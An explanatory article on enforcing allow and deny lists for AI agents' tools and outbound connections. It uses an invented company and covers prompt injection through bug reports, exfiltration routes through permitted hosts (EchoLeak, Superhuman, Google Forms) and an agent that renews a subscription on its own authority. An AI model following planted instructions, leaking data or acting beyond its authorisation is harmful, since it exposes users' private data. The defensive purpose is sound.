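# Centrally managed allow and deny lists for the tools and external systems an AI agent may contact

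## What an agent can contact and what a central list decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to send a message, query a database or run a shell command. Many of these actions reach systems that belong to somebody else. An organisation that runs several agents can list in one place which tools and outside systems they may contact, and have software block the rest. Administrators call such rules allow lists and deny lists.

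Ordinary software has less need of central allow and deny lists because it mostly contacts the systems its developers wrote into it, while an agent chooses which systems to contact as it works. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, agents can take actions their developers did not anticipate, at the speed of software, and may continue where a person or a conventional program would have stopped.

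### An example company

Marlow is an invented company that sells accounting software by subscription. It runs three agents that together use four outside systems: a code host (a service that stores source code and bug reports), a payments service, a staff chat service, and the open web.

| | Code host | Payments service | Chat service | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Reads bug reports and code, proposes changes | No need | Posts progress notes | Downloads packages, reads documentation |
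| Customer-service agent | No need | Looks up charges, issues refunds | Passes hard cases to staff | No need |
| Research agent | No need | No need | Posts summaries | Reads any public page |

The table describes what each agent needs for its job, but no technical control yet limits an agent to what is in its row. If the coding agent can run shell commands on a machine that can reach the payments service, it can try to contact that service.

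### One request, from the model to the code host

A developer at Marlow asks the coding agent to fix the bug in report 212. The agent application passes this request to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. It gets many of those descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format, on the developer's machine or over the network. The application runs a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns the name, description and expected inputs of each.

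The model itself contacts nothing. It produces a piece of structured text that names a tool, here `read_issue`, and gives the arguments, here the number 212. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person picking each one. The specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse a call, but does not make this compulsory. The client then turns the model's choice into a request. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July, Marlow's request would look roughly like this, with some required metadata left out:

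```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.codehost.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_issue

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"read_issue","arguments":{"number":212}}}
```

The MCP server runs the function behind `read_issue`, which sends a second request to the code host's address, say `api.codehost.example`. An address like this, outside the agent's environment, is a destination. The code host returns the text of the bug report to the server, which passes it through the client to the model. The model reads it and chooses the next action.

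A rule can apply to a tool or to a destination, and Marlow will want both kinds. A rule about tools controls little of what happens inside a shell command, because once the agent is allowed to use the shell, a command can connect to any host the machine can reach. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound traffic can therefore bypass higher-level controls. A rule about destinations can allow the code host, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that reads a bug report from one that deletes a repository. If an MCP server runs on the developer's laptop, its requests to other systems leave from the laptop, where Marlow can check them. If another company runs the server, Marlow sees only the agent's request to the server.

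The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves security policy, including allow and deny lists, to the host, its name for the agent application. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that many implementations omit authentication and that those which include it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. The protocol's July version tightened the authorisation procedure, but the organisation that runs the agents still decides which servers and tools to approve.

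### Why an agent's contacts need limits

Suppose members of the public can file bug reports with Marlow. The text of report 212 then comes from a stranger and goes straight into the model's input. If the stranger has hidden instructions in it, the model may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the application joins the user's request and the retrieved text into a single sequence, and that models cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on where it came from.

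The usual aim is exfiltration, which means sending confidential data to someone who should not have it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example with a bug report much like Marlow's. The agent follows an instruction buried in the report and sends the description of the latest code change to an outsider's server. That leak is small, but a password or a customer's records could leak the same way.

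Willison considers it dangerous for an agent to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta broadens the third property to include any change the agent makes to a system as well as any message it sends.

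Marlow's coding agent has all three: private code, strangers' bug reports and a connection to the web. The customer-service agent does too, since it reads strangers' messages, sees payment records and writes replies. The research agent reads strangers' pages and can send a request to any address, so it stays within Meta's rule only while it has no access to private data. Letting it read the staff chat as well as post to it would give it all three, and that might take only one more entry on the list.

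Limiting an agent's contacts mainly restricts where it can send data. In Meta's example of an email assistant, one remedy is to let the assistant write only to trusted recipients. The planted instruction still reaches the model, and the model may still follow it, but the assistant cannot send the stolen mail to the attacker. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks between 2023 and 2025, and reports that vendors usually fixed them in the same way, by blocking the route through which data could leave.

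Marlow could instead tell the model to ignore instructions in bug reports, or buy a filter that looks for them. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". Willison doubts them too, since an attacker can phrase a planted instruction in endlessly many ways. He is also "deeply suspicious" of filters whose makers claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web application security. Both measures may reduce successful attacks, and either can be used with a list. Unlike them, a list blocks requests to unlisted hosts however the attack is worded, and even when the model makes the request by honest mistake.

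However, a contact list gives little control over what an agent does at a permitted destination. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so a contact list would let the payment through even though nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A list also offers little protection when a permitted destination can publish data. A code host serves both public and private pages, so an agent with broad write access could expose private code without contacting any forbidden address.

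### Allow lists, deny lists and default deny

An allow list names what is permitted, and the software refuses everything else. A deny list names what is forbidden, and anything else is allowed or left to other rules. If an instruction in report 212 directed the coding agent to a file-sharing site that nobody at Marlow had heard of, an allow list would block the request, but a deny list alone would let it through because nobody could have known to add the site.

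Under default deny, a request that matches no entry fails. An organisation can combine this rule with both kinds of list, for instance by allowing a whole service and then denying one dangerous tool within it. OpenAI's Codex in the cloud starts from a strict form of default deny, in which the agent has no internet access until someone switches it on. That person can then start with an empty allow list, a preset of about seventy domains that software developers commonly need, or no restriction.

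The argument for default deny predates agents. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed "fail-safe defaults" among its eight design principles, meaning that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They argued that a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block legitimate access, which users soon report, while a mistake in a rule that excludes tends to allow access that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They also called for checking every access to every object, which for Marlow means that an agent must have no route around the list. The problem that agents pose appears in their glossary as "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data.

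Firewalls later applied such rules to network traffic at the edge of an organisation. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, says that these firewalls help against attackers on the internet but are less useful against attacks from inside the network, and that they cannot protect remote workers or cloud services beyond the edge. When a bug report misleads an agent, the attack comes from inside in this sense, because the agent runs on a company machine and uses valid credentials.

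Application allow lists apply the same principle to programs. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) defines one as a list of the applications and components that an organisation authorises, which its computers use to control what may run. An older NSA leaflet, *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, says the method blocked most malware of the time but that the list needs regular maintenance. For agents, this check comes too early. Marlow's approved coding agent would pass it, but could do harmless work in the morning and leak data in the afternoon because of something it had read, so the rule also has to apply to each contact the agent makes.

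### Writing the rule, deciding and enforcing

When people speak of "the list", they can easily confuse three jobs. Somebody writes the policy. One component, which NIST's *Glossary* calls the policy decision point, compares each request with the policy and decides whether to allow it. Another component, the policy enforcement point, lets the request through or stops it.

Products enforce central rules in different places. In Amazon Web Services' *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a policy engine stores the rules, and a gateway between agents and tools intercepts each request and has it evaluated before allowing or denying access. In GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, an administrator lists the allowed and denied MCP servers in one central file, and the coding applications on developers' machines enforce those lists.

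The distinction is useful for judging whether a list works. A well-written file has no effect if the application never reads it, and a correct decision has no effect if the request can take another path. NIST compares the arrangement to an airport where passengers go through one security checkpoint. Everyone in the boarding area past it counts as trusted, because the checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond its own location. NIST advises keeping that trusted area as small as possible and moving the check closer to what it protects.

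### What central management adds

Marlow could configure each agent separately. That would be manageable for three agents, but the coding agent runs on every developer's laptop, and each copy may have its own settings. A central policy lets the company write a rule once for all the applications that enforce it. GitHub's file, for example, covers the Copilot desktop app, its command-line tool and the editor VS Code. It does not cover agents from other vendors, so Marlow's rule takes effect only at the enforcement points that apply it.

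A shared gateway or proxy can also keep one log, in a single format, of every request it receives, including those it blocks. OpenAI advises organisations to record at least who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, the enforcement decision and the result. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log or only minimal operational data, so an organisation that relies on each server's own records may have little evidence for investigating an incident.

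A central list also makes access easier to withdraw. If Marlow learns that a documentation site has started to serve planted instructions, it can remove one entry instead of asking forty developers to edit their settings. The removal blocks new requests once it reaches the enforcement points. It does not cancel a credential that another service already holds, so OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. A drawback of centralisation is that a mistaken entry takes effect everywhere at once.

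None of this requires changing the code behind tools such as `read_issue`. The check can sit in the agent application, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or on the network path to the destination, so Marlow can apply a rule to a tool that another company wrote and maintains. The July version of MCP makes this easier for gateways because it puts the method and the tool's name in the request headers, as in the example above. A gateway can then refuse `delete_repository` without reading the message body.

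To enforce a rule that depends on the arguments, such as an upper limit on refunds, the gateway must read the request body, or the server's developer must mark the relevant input so that the client copies it into a header. The Model Context Protocol specification permits this for simple values such as text and whole numbers, but it requires a small change to the tool's definition. Once the check permits a call, the tool runs with all the access its credentials give it. If `read_issue` holds a credential that can also delete repositories, a flaw in its code can still cause it to delete them.

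## Choosing where the list is enforced

A request from Marlow's coding agent to the code host passes several places where software could compare it with a list. The agent application can check the request before it runs the tool. So can a hook, a small program the application runs at a set moment, such as just before each tool call. A tool gateway can inspect the call on its way to the MCP server, and an outbound proxy or firewall can inspect the outgoing connection.

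To choose between these enforcement points, Marlow needs to know what each can inspect, which routes bypass it, who can change its rules and how much work it takes to install.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an enforcement point

Marlow could write the list into the agent's instructions, but then nothing outside the model would check the requests it chooses to make. The model may ignore the list even without a prompt injection. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies, agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

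*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software in which the model proposes an action and the host application authorises it before anything runs. The paper treats governance as a property of the software around the model and does not claim that prompting or alignment alone can provide it. It presents a design and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

Telling the model what the list permits is still useful, because the model may then try to contact fewer hosts that the software will refuse.

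### Managed settings in the agent application

Managed settings are configuration that an administrator delivers to an agent application and that its user cannot override. Suppose Marlow's developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its managed settings override those in a developer's own files, the project's files and the command line, although Anthropic lists a few security settings for which a stricter value from one of those sources still applies.

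The application can check the tool and arguments of every call, so a rule can block `delete_repository` and allow `read_issue`. It controls shell access less reliably because it can compare only the text of a command with the rule. Anthropic warns that if an administrator denies the built-in fetch tool but allows the shell, the download programs `curl` and `wget` can still reach any URL. A rule against `curl` doesn't fully solve this, because the model can run the same program with a command the rule doesn't match.

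Claude Code checks an MCP server against the allow and deny lists before loading it, and again when the user reconnects it or turns it back on. The lists control whether the server may load, but do not restrict what it contacts afterwards.

Only an Owner or Primary Owner of the organisation's account can edit the settings that Anthropic's servers deliver. Settings on the device are protected from the developer if changing them requires administrator rights, as with the machine-wide part of the Windows registry. Changing the per-user part doesn't require those rights, and Anthropic calls it a convenience default rather than an enforcement channel. Protecting settings matters more for an agent than for ordinary software because an agent with an unrestricted shell has the developer's permissions and can change any settings file that the developer can.

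Managed settings are the easiest of the four to install. An administrator enters them in the vendor's console or uses device-management software to send a file to each machine, and Marlow has no new server to run. However, each agent product uses its own format, so Marlow would have to write a separate policy for each one.

### Hooks in the agent framework

A hook that runs before tool calls receives the tool's name and full arguments and can refuse the call. In an example from Anthropic, a script reads a shell command, finds that it would delete files recursively, and blocks it. The application then shows the model the reason. If the script returns no decision, the call goes on to the normal permission checks.

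A hook is ordinary code, so it can apply rules that a list cannot express. Marlow could use one to cap the refunds its customer-service agent issues, or to send each proposed call to a central policy service. But hooks have the same weakness as managed settings with shell commands, because they check the command but not the connections it opens when it runs.

A hook can also fail open, which means it permits a request it cannot check. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks a tool call by exiting with code 2, while most other error codes let the call continue. A script that crashes could therefore let through the call it was supposed to stop. Newer versions let the administrator make a failed hook block the call instead, and Marlow should use that option for any hook that enforces a list.

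Anyone who can edit the file that defines a hook can change or remove the hook, so Marlow would deliver its hooks through managed settings, which can also restrict which other hooks run. In an agent that Marlow writes itself, the development team controls the hook. The main drawback is that somebody has to write, test and maintain a program for each framework. In Claude Code, the hook also runs with the user's full access, outside the sandbox that restricts shell commands, so a flaw in the hook can cause damage.

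### A tool gateway

A tool gateway can apply one list to agents from several vendors, and it runs on a machine the agent does not control. A developer who wants to change the list has to ask the team that operates the gateway.

A gateway can check every call as it happens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this arrangement, with a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authority for each request. They warn that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

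However, a gateway inspects only what agents send to it. Shell commands and the agent's built-in fetch tool bypass it, and so do calls to any other MCP server that a developer connects directly to the agent. Marlow would need managed settings or a network rule to block those direct connections.

The gateway is also one more service to keep running. Somebody must register each MCP server with it and manage the credentials it uses, and an outage leaves every agent that depends on it without those tools. The NSA considers MCP-aware security proxies limited and still maturing, and advises caution in using them, especially with sensitive data.

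### An outbound proxy or firewall

An outbound proxy is a server that an agent's network traffic must pass through, and it checks each destination against the list. A firewall can enforce a similar list by blocking connections on the machine or at the edge of the network. Because both check the connection itself, either can stop a shell command from reaching an unlisted host, however the model wrote the command.

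How much a proxy can inspect depends on whether it decrypts the traffic. The proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox checks only the requested host name, so it cannot tell one action at a code host from another. Anthropic also cautions that any isolation that allows outbound traffic can leak data the agent can read.

Traffic that starts on somebody else's network never reaches Marlow's proxy. This includes traffic from Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure by default. Marlow could run these sessions on its own machines so that its proxy would apply. It would then have to maintain those machines, and the conversation would still go to Anthropic.

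Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* describes another option, which was still in preview. An administrator can forward traffic from agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, to a proxy service that filters it. The service supports only certain connectors (ready-made links to outside services), does not cover the agents' Bing searches, and applies one policy to the whole organisation. After switching it on, the administrator must update existing custom connectors to route their traffic through the proxy.

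A network or security team usually controls the proxy, so developers cannot change its list, although someone with administrator rights on a laptop may be able to bypass it. A proxy takes more work to set up than managed settings because Marlow has to direct all of the agent's processes through it, block direct connections, and deal with programs that stop working as a result.

### What each point covers

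In the table below, "yes" means an enforcement point can refuse an unlisted tool or destination on that route. "Partly" means it can inspect or switch off some of the route while other traffic gets past. The table assumes that the agent application runs on Marlow's own machines and that the administrator has set up each point to cover as much as it can.

| Way out | Managed settings | Hook before tool calls | Tool gateway | Outbound proxy or firewall |
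|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | Partly: matches the command's text | Partly: reads the command's text | No | Yes, by host |
| Local MCP server | Partly: can refuse the server, not its connections | Partly: reads calls, not the server's connections | Only if the server runs behind the gateway | Yes, by host, if the server's process must use it |
| Remote MCP server | Yes, by server or tool | Yes, by tool and arguments | Yes, if the agent connects through it | Yes, by host |
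| Built-in web search or fetch | Yes, by tool | Yes, by tool and arguments | No | Fetch from Marlow's network: yes. Search on the vendor's servers: no |
| Browser | Partly: can switch the browser tool off | Partly: reads the agent's commands, not the page's own requests | Only commands to a browser tool behind the gateway | Yes, by host, if the browser runs on Marlow's network |
| Vendor-hosted connector | Partly: depends on how the connector reaches the application | Partly: only calls that the local application handles | Only if the connector points to the gateway | No |

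None of the four enforcement points in the table covers every route. The outbound proxy comes closest for traffic that starts on Marlow's network, but it filters mostly by host. The other three can distinguish between tools, but none of them reliably controls what a shell command contacts.

The last row differs from the others in where the connection begins. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, when a user adds a custom connector, Claude connects to the MCP server from Anthropic's cloud, even if the user is running the desktop app on their own computer. A proxy in Marlow's office would therefore detect the laptop's traffic to Anthropic but not the connection to the MCP server.

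What an allow list covers depends on the product. In Claude Code, for example, an allow list for MCP servers does not apply to the built-in servers, including the one that controls the Chrome browser. An administrator who wants to block that server has to put it on the deny list.

### A firewall that covers only part of the agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent shows why an administrator should check a control's scope before relying on it. The agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and a firewall limits its internet access by default. A recommended allow list lets it download packages and other common dependencies. If the firewall blocks a request, the agent's pull request (its proposed code change) includes a warning that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

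However, GitHub states that the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not cover MCP servers, the setup steps that people configure to prepare the agent's environment, or anything outside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

If Marlow connected this agent to an MCP server that reads bug reports, the firewall would block a shell command to an unlisted host but would not restrict the server's own connections. An attacker who could misuse one of the server's tools might then be able to send data out. A planted bug report has less influence over the setup steps, because people wrote those commands in advance, but a compromised package installed during setup could contact any host. Marlow would have to approve the MCP servers separately and review the setup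 steps as it reviews other code.

The default settings also let a repository's administrators turn the firewall off or add their own entries to the list. The organisation's owners can prevent this by requiring the firewall on every repository and forbidding custom entries.

Anthropic's sandbox for shell commands has a similar gap. It limits network access for the commands and any processes they start, but local MCP servers, hooks and the built-in web tools run outside it. Claude Code users can close much of this gap by isolating the whole agent process. Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods rates setup effort as low for its sandbox runtime, which also encloses MCP servers and hooks, and medium for a development container.

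### Connectors that a different console governs

The same connector can reach Claude Code by three routes, each with different controls. When a developer signs in from a terminal, Claude Code fetches the connectors on the developer's Claude account, and the allow and deny lists for MCP servers apply to them. In a cloud session, the host delivers the connectors. The lists still apply, but a proxy rewrites each connector's address, so an entry with the original URL no longer matches.

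The desktop app is the exception. For sessions on the developer's machine or over a remote login, it registers connectors inside its own process, and no MCP setting applies to them. A deny list that blocks the chat connector in the terminal would leave it available to the same developer in the desktop app.

Administrators control these connectors from the organisation's settings on Claude's website, where they can block individual tools. The desktop app then withholds those tools from Claude Code. Blocking a tool also removes it from ordinary chat, so Marlow could not block it only for coding sessions. An administrator can also require approval for every call to a tool, but this setting doesn't apply to Claude Code in the desktop app, where the session's ordinary permission rules apply instead. The remaining option is to turn off Claude Code in the desktop app.

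An auditor who read only Marlow's managed settings would miss all of this. To find out whether the company had blocked a connector, the auditor would also need to check the website's settings and try the connector in each kind of session.

### What the 2026 government guidance recommends

Two sets of government advice from May 2026 deal with approved tools and outbound connections. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the first on 1 May. It is joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners including the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The second is the NSA's own advice on MCP.

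The six agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks that those versions are still secure. They want organisations to keep a trusted registry of third-party components, and to refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from the registry of agents. They also recommend deny lists and other limits that agents cannot override. The NSA advises keeping an inventory of every deployed MCP agent and tool, with its version and patch history, and scanning the network for unapproved servers.

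For outbound connections, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy or a data loss prevention system, which is software that looks for confidential data on its way out. It says the rules should name specific URLs and access methods, which is stricter than listing hosts. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot enforce such rules on encrypted connections, because it cannot read the full URL. Marlow would need a proxy that decrypts, or a gateway for the calls where a list of hosts is not enough. The NSA also recommends scanning for MCP services with unregulated paths to the internet, and prefers local MCP servers for private data.

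The joint guidance includes outbound network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval because an error would have serious consequences. If Marlow applied this to every connection, its developers would have to approve each package download, and they would probably soon stop reading the requests. A more workable interpretation is to require approval for new destinations and for transfers of sensitive data, and to use the list to allow or block the rest. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

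Neither document ranks the four enforcement points or reports a test of them. The six agencies do advise against relying on a single mechanism, and recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls.

### Picking the smallest set that covers every way out

Every enforcement point brings another list to maintain, so there is a reason to use few of them. Marlow can choose as follows:

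1. For each agent, write down every way out, including those that nobody plans to use. Note whether the connection starts on a laptop, on a company server or on a vendor's network.
2. Switch off the routes that the agent does not need. An agent without a browser needs no list for one.
3. For each remaining route, decide whether a list of hosts is enough or whether the rule must distinguish tools or arguments.
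4. Mark the points that can enforce that rule, using the product's stated limits. Count "partly" as uncovered unless another point covers the rest.
5. Choose the smallest set that leaves no route uncovered. If two sets are equally small, prefer the one whose rules the agent and its user cannot change.

Marlow's coding agent needs a shell, a local MCP server for the code host, a remote one for the chat service, and the built-in fetch tool. The company turns off the browser and the vendor-hosted connectors. An outbound proxy that covers the whole agent process can restrict the hosts on all four routes, but it cannot allow `read_issue` while blocking `delete_repository`, so Marlow adds managed settings to limit which MCP servers and tools the agent can use. If the shell can use a credential that permits deletion, a command could still send the deletion request directly to the code host, which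 the proxy allows. Neither list would stop that request, so Marlow has to give the agent a narrower credential.

The customer-service agent runs on a company server and has no shell. It needs a limit on refunds, which a gateway can enforce by reading the arguments in its tool calls. A firewall rule lets that server connect only to the gateway and the model provider, so the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

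The research agent must be able to read any public page, so a short allow list would defeat its purpose. If it uses a search tool on the vendor's servers, Marlow's proxy cannot filter the searches. Marlow could replace that tool with one that runs on its own network, or leave the searches unfiltered as long as the agent has no access to private data.

To cover the three agents, Marlow needs managed settings, a gateway and outbound filtering, and can leave out hooks for now. The agencies' advice on overlapping layers is a good reason to go beyond this minimum where a failure would do the most harm. Marlow might start with the coding agent's shell, adding a hook that blocks obviously dangerous commands before they reach the proxy.

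## Deciding which destinations and tools to permit

Once Marlow has chosen its enforcement points, it can start filling in the lists. It first has to decide what happens to a request that matches no entry.

### Default deny or a deny list alone

A deny list alone interrupts less work than an allow list. Marlow's coding agent may need a documentation site that nobody anticipated, and under default deny it has to wait until somebody adds the site. OpenAI tells Codex users that finding the right domains may take trial and error. An incomplete allow list can even stop the agent altogether. Docker's *Network policies*, the documentation for a proxy that filters traffic from isolated agents, warns that allowing only package hosts would cut a coding agent off from its own model provider. Strict lists can also lead to frequent warnings and false alarms, which train users to click through without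 thinking, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

Deny lists work best for addresses the organisation already knows. As of March 2026, Docker's proxy by default permitted all web traffic except to private networks, the machine itself and cloud metadata services, from which cloud machines read their settings and sometimes their credentials. Docker considers this suitable for development work that needs broad internet access, but recommends denying traffic by default for production systems, automated builds and untrusted code. It calls the permissive setting "allowlist mode" and the strict one "denylist mode", so an auditor should try an unlisted host instead of relying on the setting's name.

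Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that shows what a deny list can miss. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's intent could not detect the attack because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outbound traffic and file access work in this situation. A deny list would have helped only if it already included the researcher's address.

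Default deny can also reduce interruptions. Claude Code used to ask for permission at each step, and users approved about 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and limits where the agent can write files. Permission requests fell by 84 per cent because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox. The network rule accounts for only part of that fall.

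Marlow's coding and customer-service agents handle private data and need few destinations, so a default-deny policy suits both. The research agent can use a deny list that protects Marlow's internal systems, provided the agent has no private data to leak.

The same choice arises for MCP servers. Cline, which makes a coding agent, advises most organisations to keep an allow list of local servers rather than ban them all, so that developers get useful tools and someone reviews each server. It accepts open access or a light list for teams of five to twenty developers, and recommends a strict list with a formal approval process for organisations with more than a hundred.

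### A test for destinations

Anthropic used to think of an allow list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because an attacker who misleads the agent can use every function the permitted host offers. A host's good reputation is therefore not enough to justify an entry. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by a company that researches AI security, proposes several questions about what an attacker could do at a host. Marlow can combine them with its own into a test of five questions:

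1. **Does the task need this host?** The reviewer should be able to name the step that fails without it. If the agent needs one file store, the request should name that store and not the whole cloud service.
2. **Can outsiders store or receive data there?** Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, or a public page on GitHub. An agent could publish private data there, and could also read an attacker's instructions. The operator receives data too, since it can log every address the agent requests, so PromptArmor advises against listing the personal website of somebody without an established reputation.
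3. **Do many customers share the host or its parent domain?** Any customer of Amazon's cloud, including an attacker, can create an address that matches `*.amazonaws.com`.
4. **Does the host redirect or fetch other addresses?** A redirect sends the agent on to another site. A link-preview service may contact the other site itself, where Marlow's proxy cannot see the connection.
5. **Can Marlow separate reading from writing?** Codex's cloud agent, for example, has a setting that permits only the request methods normally used for reading. This helps if the host really does treat such requests as reads. The address of a read request can still carry data to whoever runs the host.

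Few useful hosts pass all five. When a host fails, Marlow can sometimes narrow the entry to certain paths or methods, replace the host with one it controls, or refuse the request. The table applies the test to some destinations developers have proposed for the coding agent.

| Proposed destination | What the test finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code host's API | The agent needs it, but strangers can have accounts there | Permit, and restrict which accounts and repositories the agent can write to |
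| Public package registry | The agent needs downloads, but anyone can publish | Use a company-run copy that accepts no uploads from agents |
| Documentation site of a well-known library | Its operator can log requests, but visitors cannot post | Permit reading |
| All addresses at a cloud storage provider | The agent needs one file store, but any customer can create another | Permit only the exact address of Marlow's store |
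| Link-preview service | No task needs it, and it fetches any address | Refuse |

### A test for tools and MCP servers

A tool needs a separate test because a permitted host may offer both harmless and dangerous tools. The reviewer starts with the publisher. Marlow already depends on the company that runs its code host, so it can use that company's own MCP server without trusting anyone new, but using a stranger's server for the same host would mean trusting the stranger as well. Cline recommends checking that a server's maintainers are active and follow sound security practices.

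The next thing to check is the source code. With a local server, Marlow can read the code and pin the version, so that the program stays the same after approval. It has no such assurance with a server that another company runs because, as Anthropic points out, a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory, and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and to try them first with fake data in a contained environment.

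Then the reviewer lists the credentials the server will hold and the data it can reach. Anthropic observes that an organisation can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that can change production data. Cline adds that the server must handle data in a way that meets the organisation's legal and compliance requirements. This matters most when another company hosts the server, because normal use then sends data outside Marlow's systems.

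The decision to permit a tool should also take into account the data it brings in. A server can pass every check for malicious code and still deliver a planted instruction, for example from a project's README file, the page that introduces the project to readers. Marlow should therefore apply Meta's Rule of Two to each new tool together with the tools the agent already has.

Finally, the reviewer asks which tools have effects that nobody can undo. Marlow can close a mistaken bug report and reopen it later, but it may not be able to recover a refund or recall a message. For such tools, it can require a person's approval, limit the arguments, or leave the tool off the list.

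A tool's effects can be easy to underestimate. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could include images from outside sites. When the user opened a message, the request for an image could leak data, including links that gave access to the user's files. A reviewer who considered only who receives the email could have missed this risk, because it depended on how the mail program displays a message.

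### Published cases of data leaving through a permitted host

Security researchers have shown several times that an assistant can leak private data to a host on its allow list. In three well-documented cases, the host belonged to a reputable company.

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email, files and chats. Its web page has a Content Security Policy, a list of hosts from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. The browser requests an image as soon as it appears in an answer, and the image's address can carry data, so the policy also limits where data can go.

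Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reproduced the policy's entries for images, which included `*.teams.microsoft.com`, for Microsoft's chat service. One service under that wildcard would fetch any outside address given to it, so the browser contacted only Microsoft, as the policy required, and Microsoft's server passed the data on. An attacker could start the leak with an email, without the employee clicking on anything.

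The faulty allow list was part of Microsoft's product, and Ravia knew of no setting that a customer's administrator could have used to prevent an attack through it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that attackers had used it. They recommend denying all hosts by default, avoiding wildcards, and permitting only those of the product's own hosts that it needs. The faulty entry already named one of Microsoft's own hosts, so a reviewer would also have had to check whether that host fetches content from other addresses. Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and ran no experiments, so their assessment of which defences would have worked is theoretical.

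The pattern recurred in June 2026. The security company Varonis found a flaw called SearchLeak in the same product. The Next Web reported that the flaw could expose email, calendar entries and files after one click. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, traced the last step of the attack to a service in Microsoft's Bing search engine that fetches other addresses. Bing was already on the list that Ravia reproduced a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

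#### Superhuman

The email program Superhuman had an AI assistant and a similar list for its web page. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* identifies `docs.google.com` as the faulty entry. That host serves both Google Docs and Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the responses. A form can accept a response through the URL of an ordinary read request, so loading an "image" from the permitted host was enough to submit private data. In one test, a single answer from the assistant leaked parts of more than forty emails.

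A rule that allowed only reading methods would not have stopped this, because the browser made a read request. The reviewer would have had to check what else Google offers on the same host. PromptArmor reported the problem on 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days later, deployed a first patch the next day, and had released further patches by publication on 12 January 2026. An administrator can fix such an entry by removing the host or narrowing the entry to paths that cannot accept outsiders' forms.

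Google Forms was a problem again a few months later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how emails leaked through it from OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor reported the leak in April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it.

#### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which can contact only a few outside hosts. These have included `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to reach the model. That host also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer.

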